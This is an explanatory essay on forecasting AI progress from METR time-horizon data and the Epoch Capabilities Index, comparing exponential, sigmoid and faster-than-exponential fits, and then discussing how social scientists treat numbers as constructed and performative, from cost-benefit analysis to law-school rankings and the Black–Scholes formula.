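To extend the line, a forecaster picks a target. METR's original paper used 167 working hours, or about a month of full-time work. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, so reaching 167 hours requires about 3.8 doublings. That takes 11 months at 89 days per doubling (January 2027), 16 months at 131 days (June 2027) and 24 months at 196 days (February 2028).

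The starting point is uncertain as well. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The table shows how long each trend takes to reach 167 hours from the middle and from the two ends of that interval:

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
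|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 131 days | 21 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 196 days | 32 months | 24 months | 9 months |

Extrapolators can usually tolerate a rough starting point, but this interval spans a factor of 12, so the starting point matters about as much as the slope.

The original paper's extrapolation reached 167 hours in 2030, according to one of its main authors in METR's note on the measure's limits. Even the slowest line in the table now reaches it in early 2028, because models released after the paper exceeded the old trend.

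### How much the analysis moves the numbers

Most of the uncertainty is at the top of the range. A horizon is well defined only if the test includes tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that left METR with little to set an upper bound with. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours, and METR measured human times for only five of the 31.

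METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon would move if METR had picked different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of curve.

In its March note, METR measured several of those errors. The first was a software mistake that penalized steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons in general. When METR fixed it on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

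The shape of the curve is a subtler problem. Under a logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, but models do occasionally fail such tasks. A few of these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR scored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. So a model with strictly better results can get a shorter 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

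Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had a larger effect on Opus 4.6, cutting its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems, which involve optimising code or models, something Opus 4.6 is generally good at. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised RE-Bench material. METR concluded that a few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially.

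The human completion times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Correcting for them might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that it is very unsure of this.

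*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that used mostly AI-written code, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the slope. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This supports extrapolators' habit of trusting the slope more than the individual points. However, the reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, which would make the long tasks look too short and the slope wrong.

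These checks don't test whether the tasks are the right ones. In its March note, METR ranks the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction even within software. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, according to METR's note on limits, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The method can also fail altogether. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should track the hours it takes, did not correlate with the models' success.

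METR's note also explains why there is no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the marking. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from the chart how long a task it can give a model.

### The November 2026 suite

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks on METR's revised suite that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, their time horizon is doubling about every 110 days.

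This allows a rough check of the three extrapolations. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the 89-day trend gives about 62 hours for September 2026, the 131-day trend 37 hours and the 196-day trend 25 hours. A working week of about 40 hours is closest to the 131-day trend. The suite has changed, the starting value was very uncertain and the new figure is second-hand, but the result counts somewhat against the 196-day trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to 167 hours around April 2027.

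The new figures apply to tasks that a program can mark. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Companies can most easily train models by trial and reward where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so the trend may be steepest in the work that METR can most easily measure.

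### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without human times. It relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. If some pupils took both papers, their results show how much harder one was than the other, and that puts everyone on the same scale. Epoch treats AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the questions:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

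*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the discrimination, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates every *C*, *D* and α together from a large table of scores with many missing entries.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The gains in percentage points shrink, but each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7. The ECI can therefore still measure progress on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered.

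METR's formula has the same form, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, a time horizon is an item response model tied to an outside quantity, human time. This gives METR a result in hours, but it needs to know how long people take on every task. Epoch can combine benchmarks without that information, but its units have no meaning outside the index. It chose the scale by convention, and when it later changed the scale, GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150.

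Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A METR investigation of Anthropic found that, counting unreleased models, progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

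### Steady on one axis, explosive on the other

If scores rise 14 points a year, a model scoring 150 today would be followed in two years by one scoring 178. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days would grow 48-fold over the same period. Much of the contrast between steady improvement on the first chart and explosive growth on the second comes from the choice of vertical axis.

The ECI is logarithmic by construction, because adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. A straight ECI line therefore means exponentially growing odds, which would curve upwards if plotted directly. METR's chart can likewise become a straight line if the axis shows log *h*. Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence of the link between the two measures. They calculated an ability score for each model from METR's data, with no units of time, and when they rescaled the scores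 to fit the chart, the points nearly coincided with METR's.

Horizons from METR's January 2026 table show how much the axis can change the story:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Gain on the row above, in minutes | Gain on the row above, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 154 | 1.8 |
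| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 106 | 0.6 |

The three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 brought almost twice as much progress as the two years from GPT-4 to Sonnet 3.7 when progress is counted in minutes, but about a seventh as much when it is counted in doublings. Both comparisons are correct and use the same measurements.

Employers pay for hours of work, but the number of hours in a task depends on which people METR times doing it. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will show exponential growth in hours. Hours also give odd results as a literal measure of capability, since they would put Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, further ahead of Opus 4.5, at about five, than Opus 4.5 was ahead of a machine that could do nothing.

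The log of task length isn't a natural scale for difficulty either. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the log of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes and climbed almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both tenfold gains as the same size. Their version predicted held-out results better than the curve they compared it with, and it put some models' horizons outside METR's published intervals. They don't dispute the overall exponential trend, and they see no particular reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same pattern.

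The ECI's scale depends on the assumption that success follows the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, differing only in position and steepness. If Epoch let the curve's shape vary freely, the ECI could rank the models but not measure the distances between them.

Changing a chart's axis does not change a forecast already made from a fitted line. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, a model reaches 167 hours on the same date whether the chart shows hours, their logarithms or any other scale that preserves their order. But whether the trend is described as "steady" or "accelerating" does depend on the axis.

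## When is it reasonable to expect a straight line to continue?

A fitted line gives a date for any target if the trend continues. All of METR's data points are from the past, so forecasters need some further reason to expect the recent rate either to continue or to change.

### The case for the recent rate

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, made the case for extrapolation in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepts the common objection that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine before it levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But we can't tell from this when a trend will level off, and it may grow enormously first.

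Alexander thinks that people who name a date for the end of a trend usually name one too early. For example, the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates were about to flatten out in countries where they went on falling. He also cites a series of solar power projections that kept showing growth about to stall. Those come from the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes (Alexander credits a "World Energy Organization"). The agency says they are scenarios of what governments' stated policies would lead to, not forecasts. Many readers treated them as forecasts anyway, so the example still partly supports his point.

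Alexander picked these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. Other trends did break, including the 3.4-month doubling of training compute and the yearly doubling of computing power per dollar that Kurzweil extrapolated.

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's record. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. The rule assumes that you come upon a process at a random point in its life, so the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A process that has run for *a* years will end within the next *b* years only if you arrived in the last *b*/(*a* + *b*) of its life, so the probability that it ends by then is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes *a* seven years. The chance of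 a break within two years is then 2/9, or 22%, and the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

The answer depends on when the trend began. Korenblit, in a forum comment, fitted a line with one bend to METR's data and found that the bend came in early 2024 and the slope was much steeper afterward. If the current trend began then, it was a little over two years old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives nearly even odds that it will break within two years. Anyone who extrapolates from METR's 89-day doubling time is relying on this younger trend.

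Lindy's law is only a fallback for people with no model of AI progress. Alexander says that anyone who expects progress to level off soon should either present a model, with figures for data-centre growth and algorithmic improvement, or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

### The Wharton forecast

Alexander's prime example of a mistaken sigmoid came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the newer data:

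*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's date.

A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the suite METR then used, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of about 92 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) about 137. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been between about three and four and a half hours.

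Newer models were already passing the ceiling. METR's January 2026 table listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. That model came out five days after the last one in the paper, though METR had tested it on a revised suite that also raised GPT-5's figure. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month as the preprint. METR measured it at 14.5 hours and later corrected the figure to 12, as the forum user tdko noted. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

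The straight line did better but was also too low. Extending METR's 196-day doubling time from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes gives just under seven hours for February 2026. That is within the interval for Opus 4.6 but well below the central estimate. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and wrote the next month that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

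The sigmoid had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about five minutes and 18 minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, getting GPT-2's horizon completely wrong barely changes a curve's score, while missing GPT-5's by half an hour changes it a lot. METR's fit was bound to do worse on this measure because it minimises errors in the logarithm, which gives old and new models equal weight. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair, and that they scored every curve on the same points they had fitted it to. An error of five minutes is also far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements of strong models.

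Their second model is mechanistic. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that a product of staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last sigmoid bends, and then flattens. Kurzweil had described much the same cascade but assumed that a new curve would always arrive. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of that, and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

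That is a reasonable way to think about a bend, but the forecasts were again too low. The two-part model roughly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's old trend would have reached 12 hours around that July, but Opus 4.6 reached it in February. By September, GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a time horizon of about a working week.

The paper's claim became firmer over the same months. The preprint had a question as its title and called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and what happened to the first curve supports that request.

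### Four curves through the same points

The failure of one sigmoid doesn't show that the exponential is right. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) compared four possible shapes on equal terms. METR calculates the horizons first and then fits a trend to them, but Moss estimated the difficulty of each task for AI, the ability of each model, and the change in ability with release date all together. One shape was a straight line, which on his ability scale means exponentially growing horizons. The others were a quadratic that speeds up, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

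All four fitted METR's data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) about equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067, as Moss reports. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25.) A second score, for predicting results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The forecasts were far apart:

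| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
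| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year level matters because the group behind *AI 2027* has linked it to fully automated coding. Moss's dates for a month are later than those calculated from Opus 4.6, partly because his data stop earlier and partly because his month seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours rather than 167 working hours. He warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

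Someone from METR replied that it had data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full data, and the scores were even closer together. No single smooth curve fitted the change of pace around 2024 well. He did find evidence against a slowdown, because the power law could have bent downwards but bent upwards instead. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data did not change his starting guess about that date at all.

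Modis showed that a sigmoid far below its ceiling looks exponential, and rough measurements can hide the difference for some months after the inflection point. Let *D* be the doubling time in the early years and *m* the number of months since the inflection point. The early exponential, if it continued, would exceed the sigmoid by a factor of 1 + 2^(*m*/*D*). With a doubling time of four months, that gives:

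| Months from the inflection point | Sigmoid as a share of its ceiling | Exponential divided by sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 12 before | 11% | 1.1 |
| 4 before | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 after | 67% | 3 |
| 8 after | 80% | 5 |
| 12 after | 89% | 9 |

The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. With measurements that rough, a single model a few months past the inflection point would look much like one on the exponential. Several models in a row below the line would be better evidence of a slowdown, but by then the sigmoid would have little room left to grow. Points still on the line can rule out low ceilings, as they ruled out Wharton's, but not high ones.

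The forecast therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand about the shape of the trend. Moss acknowledges this, and gives the example of someone who assigns equal weight to the quadratic and the power law and none to the straight line. That person's forecast date comes partly from the data but mostly from the choice of curves.

### Forecasting the inputs

Forecasters can better judge whether a trend will continue when they know what is causing it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists know that burning fossil fuels drives that curve, so they can forecast emissions and work out the concentration from them. If emissions fell sharply, they would not expect the past trend to continue.

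Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to do the same for time horizons. Their model has three steps:

1. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the compute used in training, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*.
2. Algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments, *E*, according to d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ. New ideas may get harder to find as *A* rises. After a while, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.
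3. From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and total research compute grew at steady rates. In this model that means the horizon is a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute.

If compute growth halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 262.

To test the third step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the developers had kept the algorithms nearly the same. Horizon and compute made a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families. The test covered only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

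They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the trend alone suggests.

Those dates start from the slower trend that METR reported in 2025. In the model, the slowdown delays only the growth that comes after it. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they reach a working month in 2027, before compute growth is due to slow, so the slowdown would mainly affect longer horizons. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that inputs will grow fast enough to reach a month-long horizon on trend, but a forecast of a 125-year horizon depends on what AI companies can afford in the 2030s.

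AI progress also depends on inputs other than compute. Ge and colleagues attribute the flattening of base models to the prohibitive cost of scaling up model size and data. Alexander says researchers keep finding new ways to generate data, but nobody knows how long they can continue. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* raised the possibility that training models to act as agents had given a one-off boost in 2024 and 2025, though METR thought this training was more likely to speed up the trend. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and capital investment among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because compute trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are betting their own money.

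Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems could take over much of the research and this sped up algorithmic progress, horizons could keep growing quickly while compute growth slowed. Their model excludes this possibility by assumption, so its results are not evidence against it.

### Faster than exponential

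Some extrapolators expect the line on the log plot to bend upwards. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known example. Its timelines model, by Eli Lifland and colleagues, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* defines as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons. Lifland put the chance of faster-than-exponential growth at 45%, before counting any help AI might give to AI research. In those cases, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

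If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take *D*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) months. With *D* at four months and *r* at 0.9, ten doublings take 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant pace, and twenty take 35 months, compared with 80. The total never exceeds *D*/(1 − *r*), or 40 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. That date depends mostly on the assumed value of *r* and not at all on today's horizon, so a model with a one-second horizon and a model with a one-day horizon would reach infinity on the same date with the same *D* and *r*.

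METR's original paper gives an argument for such a bend. An AGI could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds AGI, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts, which could be after the horizon has passed any length that people care about. Moss's straight line, for example, reaches a horizon of 125 years in 2032 without bending.

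In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, attacked the model at length. Much of it was about how little justification there was for the faster-than-exponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by someone who had already experimented with the simulation code, agreed on this point. The respondent had set the probability of that curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strangely it behaved.

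Lifland had read a draft of the critique and promised several changes. He released an updated model, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland still found faster-than-exponential growth plausible. He defended publishing an imperfect model because it showed where the scenario's dates came from and let others criticise and improve it, as titotal had done. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't support the curve. A successor model of December 2025 lets users set how much easier or harder each doubling gets, including a value that makes the curve a plain exponential in effective compute.

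A third-party review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Moss's reanalysis, eight months after the critique, suggests that even a close match would have settled little, because the quadratic fitted no better than the straight line. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also found the faster-than-exponential claim poorly supported so far on METR's measure. It preferred to compare AI's reliability with people's on tasks of the same length, and on that basis estimated that AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives less weight to its data on human reliability because the participants had weak incentives to finish the long tasks.

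Alexander asks people who predict a levelling-off to explain what will cause it, and people who predict an upward bend should do the same. The most plausible cause of an upward bend is AI that speeds up AI research. METR wrote in a 2025 paper that substantial automation of that research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and second-hand figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest they now have. The companies building these systems are best placed to see whether AI is speeding up their research, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that they measure this in a standard way.

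## What do social scientists mean when they say numbers are constructed and performative?

Investors, rivals and regulators will act on whatever figures AI companies publish about how much AI is speeding up the companies' research. Sociologists, historians and anthropologists have spent decades studying numbers that people act on, mostly outside AI. When they call a number "constructed", they mean that people had to make choices before they could count anything. When they call a number, model or forecast "performative", they mean that using it changes the thing it describes. Neither word means "false", although people who argue about AI charts sometimes treat them as if they did.

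### Why officials adopt rules of calculation

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public officials came to rely so heavily on calculation because outsiders had stopped trusting their judgement, rather than because they wanted to be like physicists. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways.

In the early twentieth century, people usually accepted the US Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) recounts that the Corps's budgets grew at the same time, which brought it stronger opponents. Electric utilities, which disliked competition from public dams, argued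 that the Corps had overvalued its electricity by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals, made similar complaints about freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates.

The interest rate mattered because analysts value a future dollar at less than a present one, and the rate sets how much less. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. At 3% a year, those benefits are worth $12.9 million today, so the dam passes with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29. At 5%, they are worth $9.1 million, and it fails with a ratio of 0.91.

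The worst fight was over the Kings River in California, where both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted the same project. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Afterwards, the government pushed for uniform methods, and agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

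Porter concludes that strict rules of calculation appeal most to experts whose position is weak. Secure professions can ask people to trust their judgement, as doctors did until recently, while less secure ones give up discretion to gain credibility. In a later essay, also called *Trust in Numbers*, Porter writes that the engineers adopted the new method reluctantly and that he does not mean to condemn calculation. In an interview, Porter and Florin's *The Greatest Number*, he said that following rules also "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. Welfare office staff who followed their sympathies would probably favour people like themselves.

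METR's reliance on automatic marking offers similar protection against charges of favouritism, and gives up discretion in the same way.

### Common scales and new categories

A benefit-cost ratio for a dam combines electricity, flood protection and flooded farmland into one number. In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called this commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity. Espeland had studied another dispute over a dam, the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell. Analysts wanted to compare the plans on common terms. The Yavapai answered that the land was part of who they were and that no sum could stand in for it. Putting any price on the land, even a very high one, meant rejecting their position. The government eventually dropped the dam.

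Commensuration also makes a trend line possible. Fixing a bug and training a classifier have little in common, but METR expresses both in hours of skilled work, so it can plot them on one axis. Readers then lose sight of every difference between the tasks except how many hours they take.

Alain Desrosières, a statistician at France's national statistics office and a historian of statistics, described quantifying as agreeing on a convention and then measuring. *The Economics of Convention and Statistics* (Desrosières 2011) connects this idea with a school of economics that studies how people coordinate through conventions.

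Unemployment is one of his examples. Nineteenth-century officials counted the poor and distinguished those who could not work from those who supposedly would not. To count the unemployed, officials needed the idea of a regular job that a person could lose through no fault of their own. Once governments had labour exchanges and unemployment insurance, people registered as unemployed, claimed benefits on that basis and described themselves that way. The statistics recorded people who were really out of work, but they also helped make "the unemployed" a group that a government could have a policy about.

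### When a measure starts to matter

Espeland and Michael Sauder, another sociologist, studied how annual rankings affect organisations. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every accredited American law school on a single scale, but in most other fields it ranks only the top 25 or 50 schools. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 137 law-school administrators and faculty members. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they found that most schools had strategies for manipulating their position and many spent heavily in "a kind of arms race".

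Espeland and Sauder use the term "reactivity" for people changing what they do because someone is measuring them. Reactivity can make a measure more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a school rises a few places in a ranking by chance. Better-qualified applicants then choose it and its average entrance scores go up, so its higher place in the next ranking reflects a real difference.

Schools can also raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Some moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Schools could also count a graduate's job in a beauty salon the same as a job at a law firm, until the magazine and the American Bar Association tightened the rules. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) quotes Sauder calling this "a continual game" in which schools find a way around each improvement. Deans have reason to blame rankings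 for their own decisions, so interviews with them are imperfect evidence, but the rule changes are independent evidence of gaming.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and a founder of programme evaluation, had already stated a general rule about gaming numbers. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. It appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974. One of his examples, retold in *Campbell's Law*, is the share of crimes that the police solve. A force that records 1,000 crimes and solves 300 has a rate of 30%. If officers stop recording 250 complaints they don't expect to solve, the rate rises to 300 out of 750, or 40%, without any more crimes being solved. Pressure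 to solve more cases may also distort police work itself, by leading officers to press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit.

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar rule through monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for money supply growth, because the two had moved together in the past. In Goodhart's own account, which *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces, the oil shock and other disturbances would have loosened the relationship anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

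The version most people know is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern (1997) was writing about audits of British universities in *Improving ratings*. One of her points was that the more students are expected to get an upper-second degree, the less anyone can learn from the degree about a particular student. Her wording drops Goodhart's "tend to", which is an important hedge. Chipmakers treated Moore's law as a target for decades, but the transistor count remained a good measure because it was hard to fake. How badly a target damages a measure depends on how easily people can raise the score without doing the thing it stands for.

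### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

The best-known case of performativity comes from finance. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a future date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what one should cost:

*C* = *S* · N(*d*₁) − *K*e^(−*rT*) · N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*]/(σ√*T*), and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*

*C* is the price of the option, *S* the current share price, *K* the fixed price, *T* the time left and *r* the interest rate. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the fraction of the area under a bell curve that lies below a given point. The share's volatility, σ, is how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up everything except σ, and they can run the formula backwards to find the σ that a market price implies. The formula can be tested because σ belongs to the share, so options on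 the same share with the same end date should all imply the same σ, whatever their *K*.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied how traders there used the formula, and found that it fitted market prices poorly at first. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders took onto the exchange floor. They sold options that looked expensive by the formula and bought ones that looked cheap, which pushed prices towards the formula. For some years it fitted very well. After the stock-market crash of October 1987, traders charged more for protection against large falls, and implied volatility has varied with *K* ever since.

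MacKenzie distinguished four claims that people tend to blur when they call a model performative:

| MacKenzie's term | What it claims | In the options market |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People use the model | Traders carried price sheets |
| Effective performativity | Using the model changes outcomes | Their trades moved prices |
| Barnesian performativity | Using the model makes the world more like it | Prices moved closer to the formula |
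| Counterperformativity | Using the model makes the world less like it | Hedging that relied on option theory may have worsened the 1987 crash |

The third term is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes. MacKenzie (2006) had at first named it after J. L. Austin, the philosopher who pointed out that saying "I promise" can be the act of promising. The philosopher Uskali Mäki argues in *Performativity* that the vocabulary still misrepresents Austin's idea, because it confuses causing something with constituting it. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, but using a formula only causes prices to move. He seems right, and treating performativity as causal is also more useful for forecasts, since evidence can count for or against a causal claim.

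Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns against defining performativity too loosely. People make markets, so everything in a market is performed in a trivial sense. MacKenzie rejects the "crude" claim that any formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. Traders who relied on a sufficiently bad formula would have lost money and given it up. So Black–Scholes could shape prices partly because it was already a fairly good theory.

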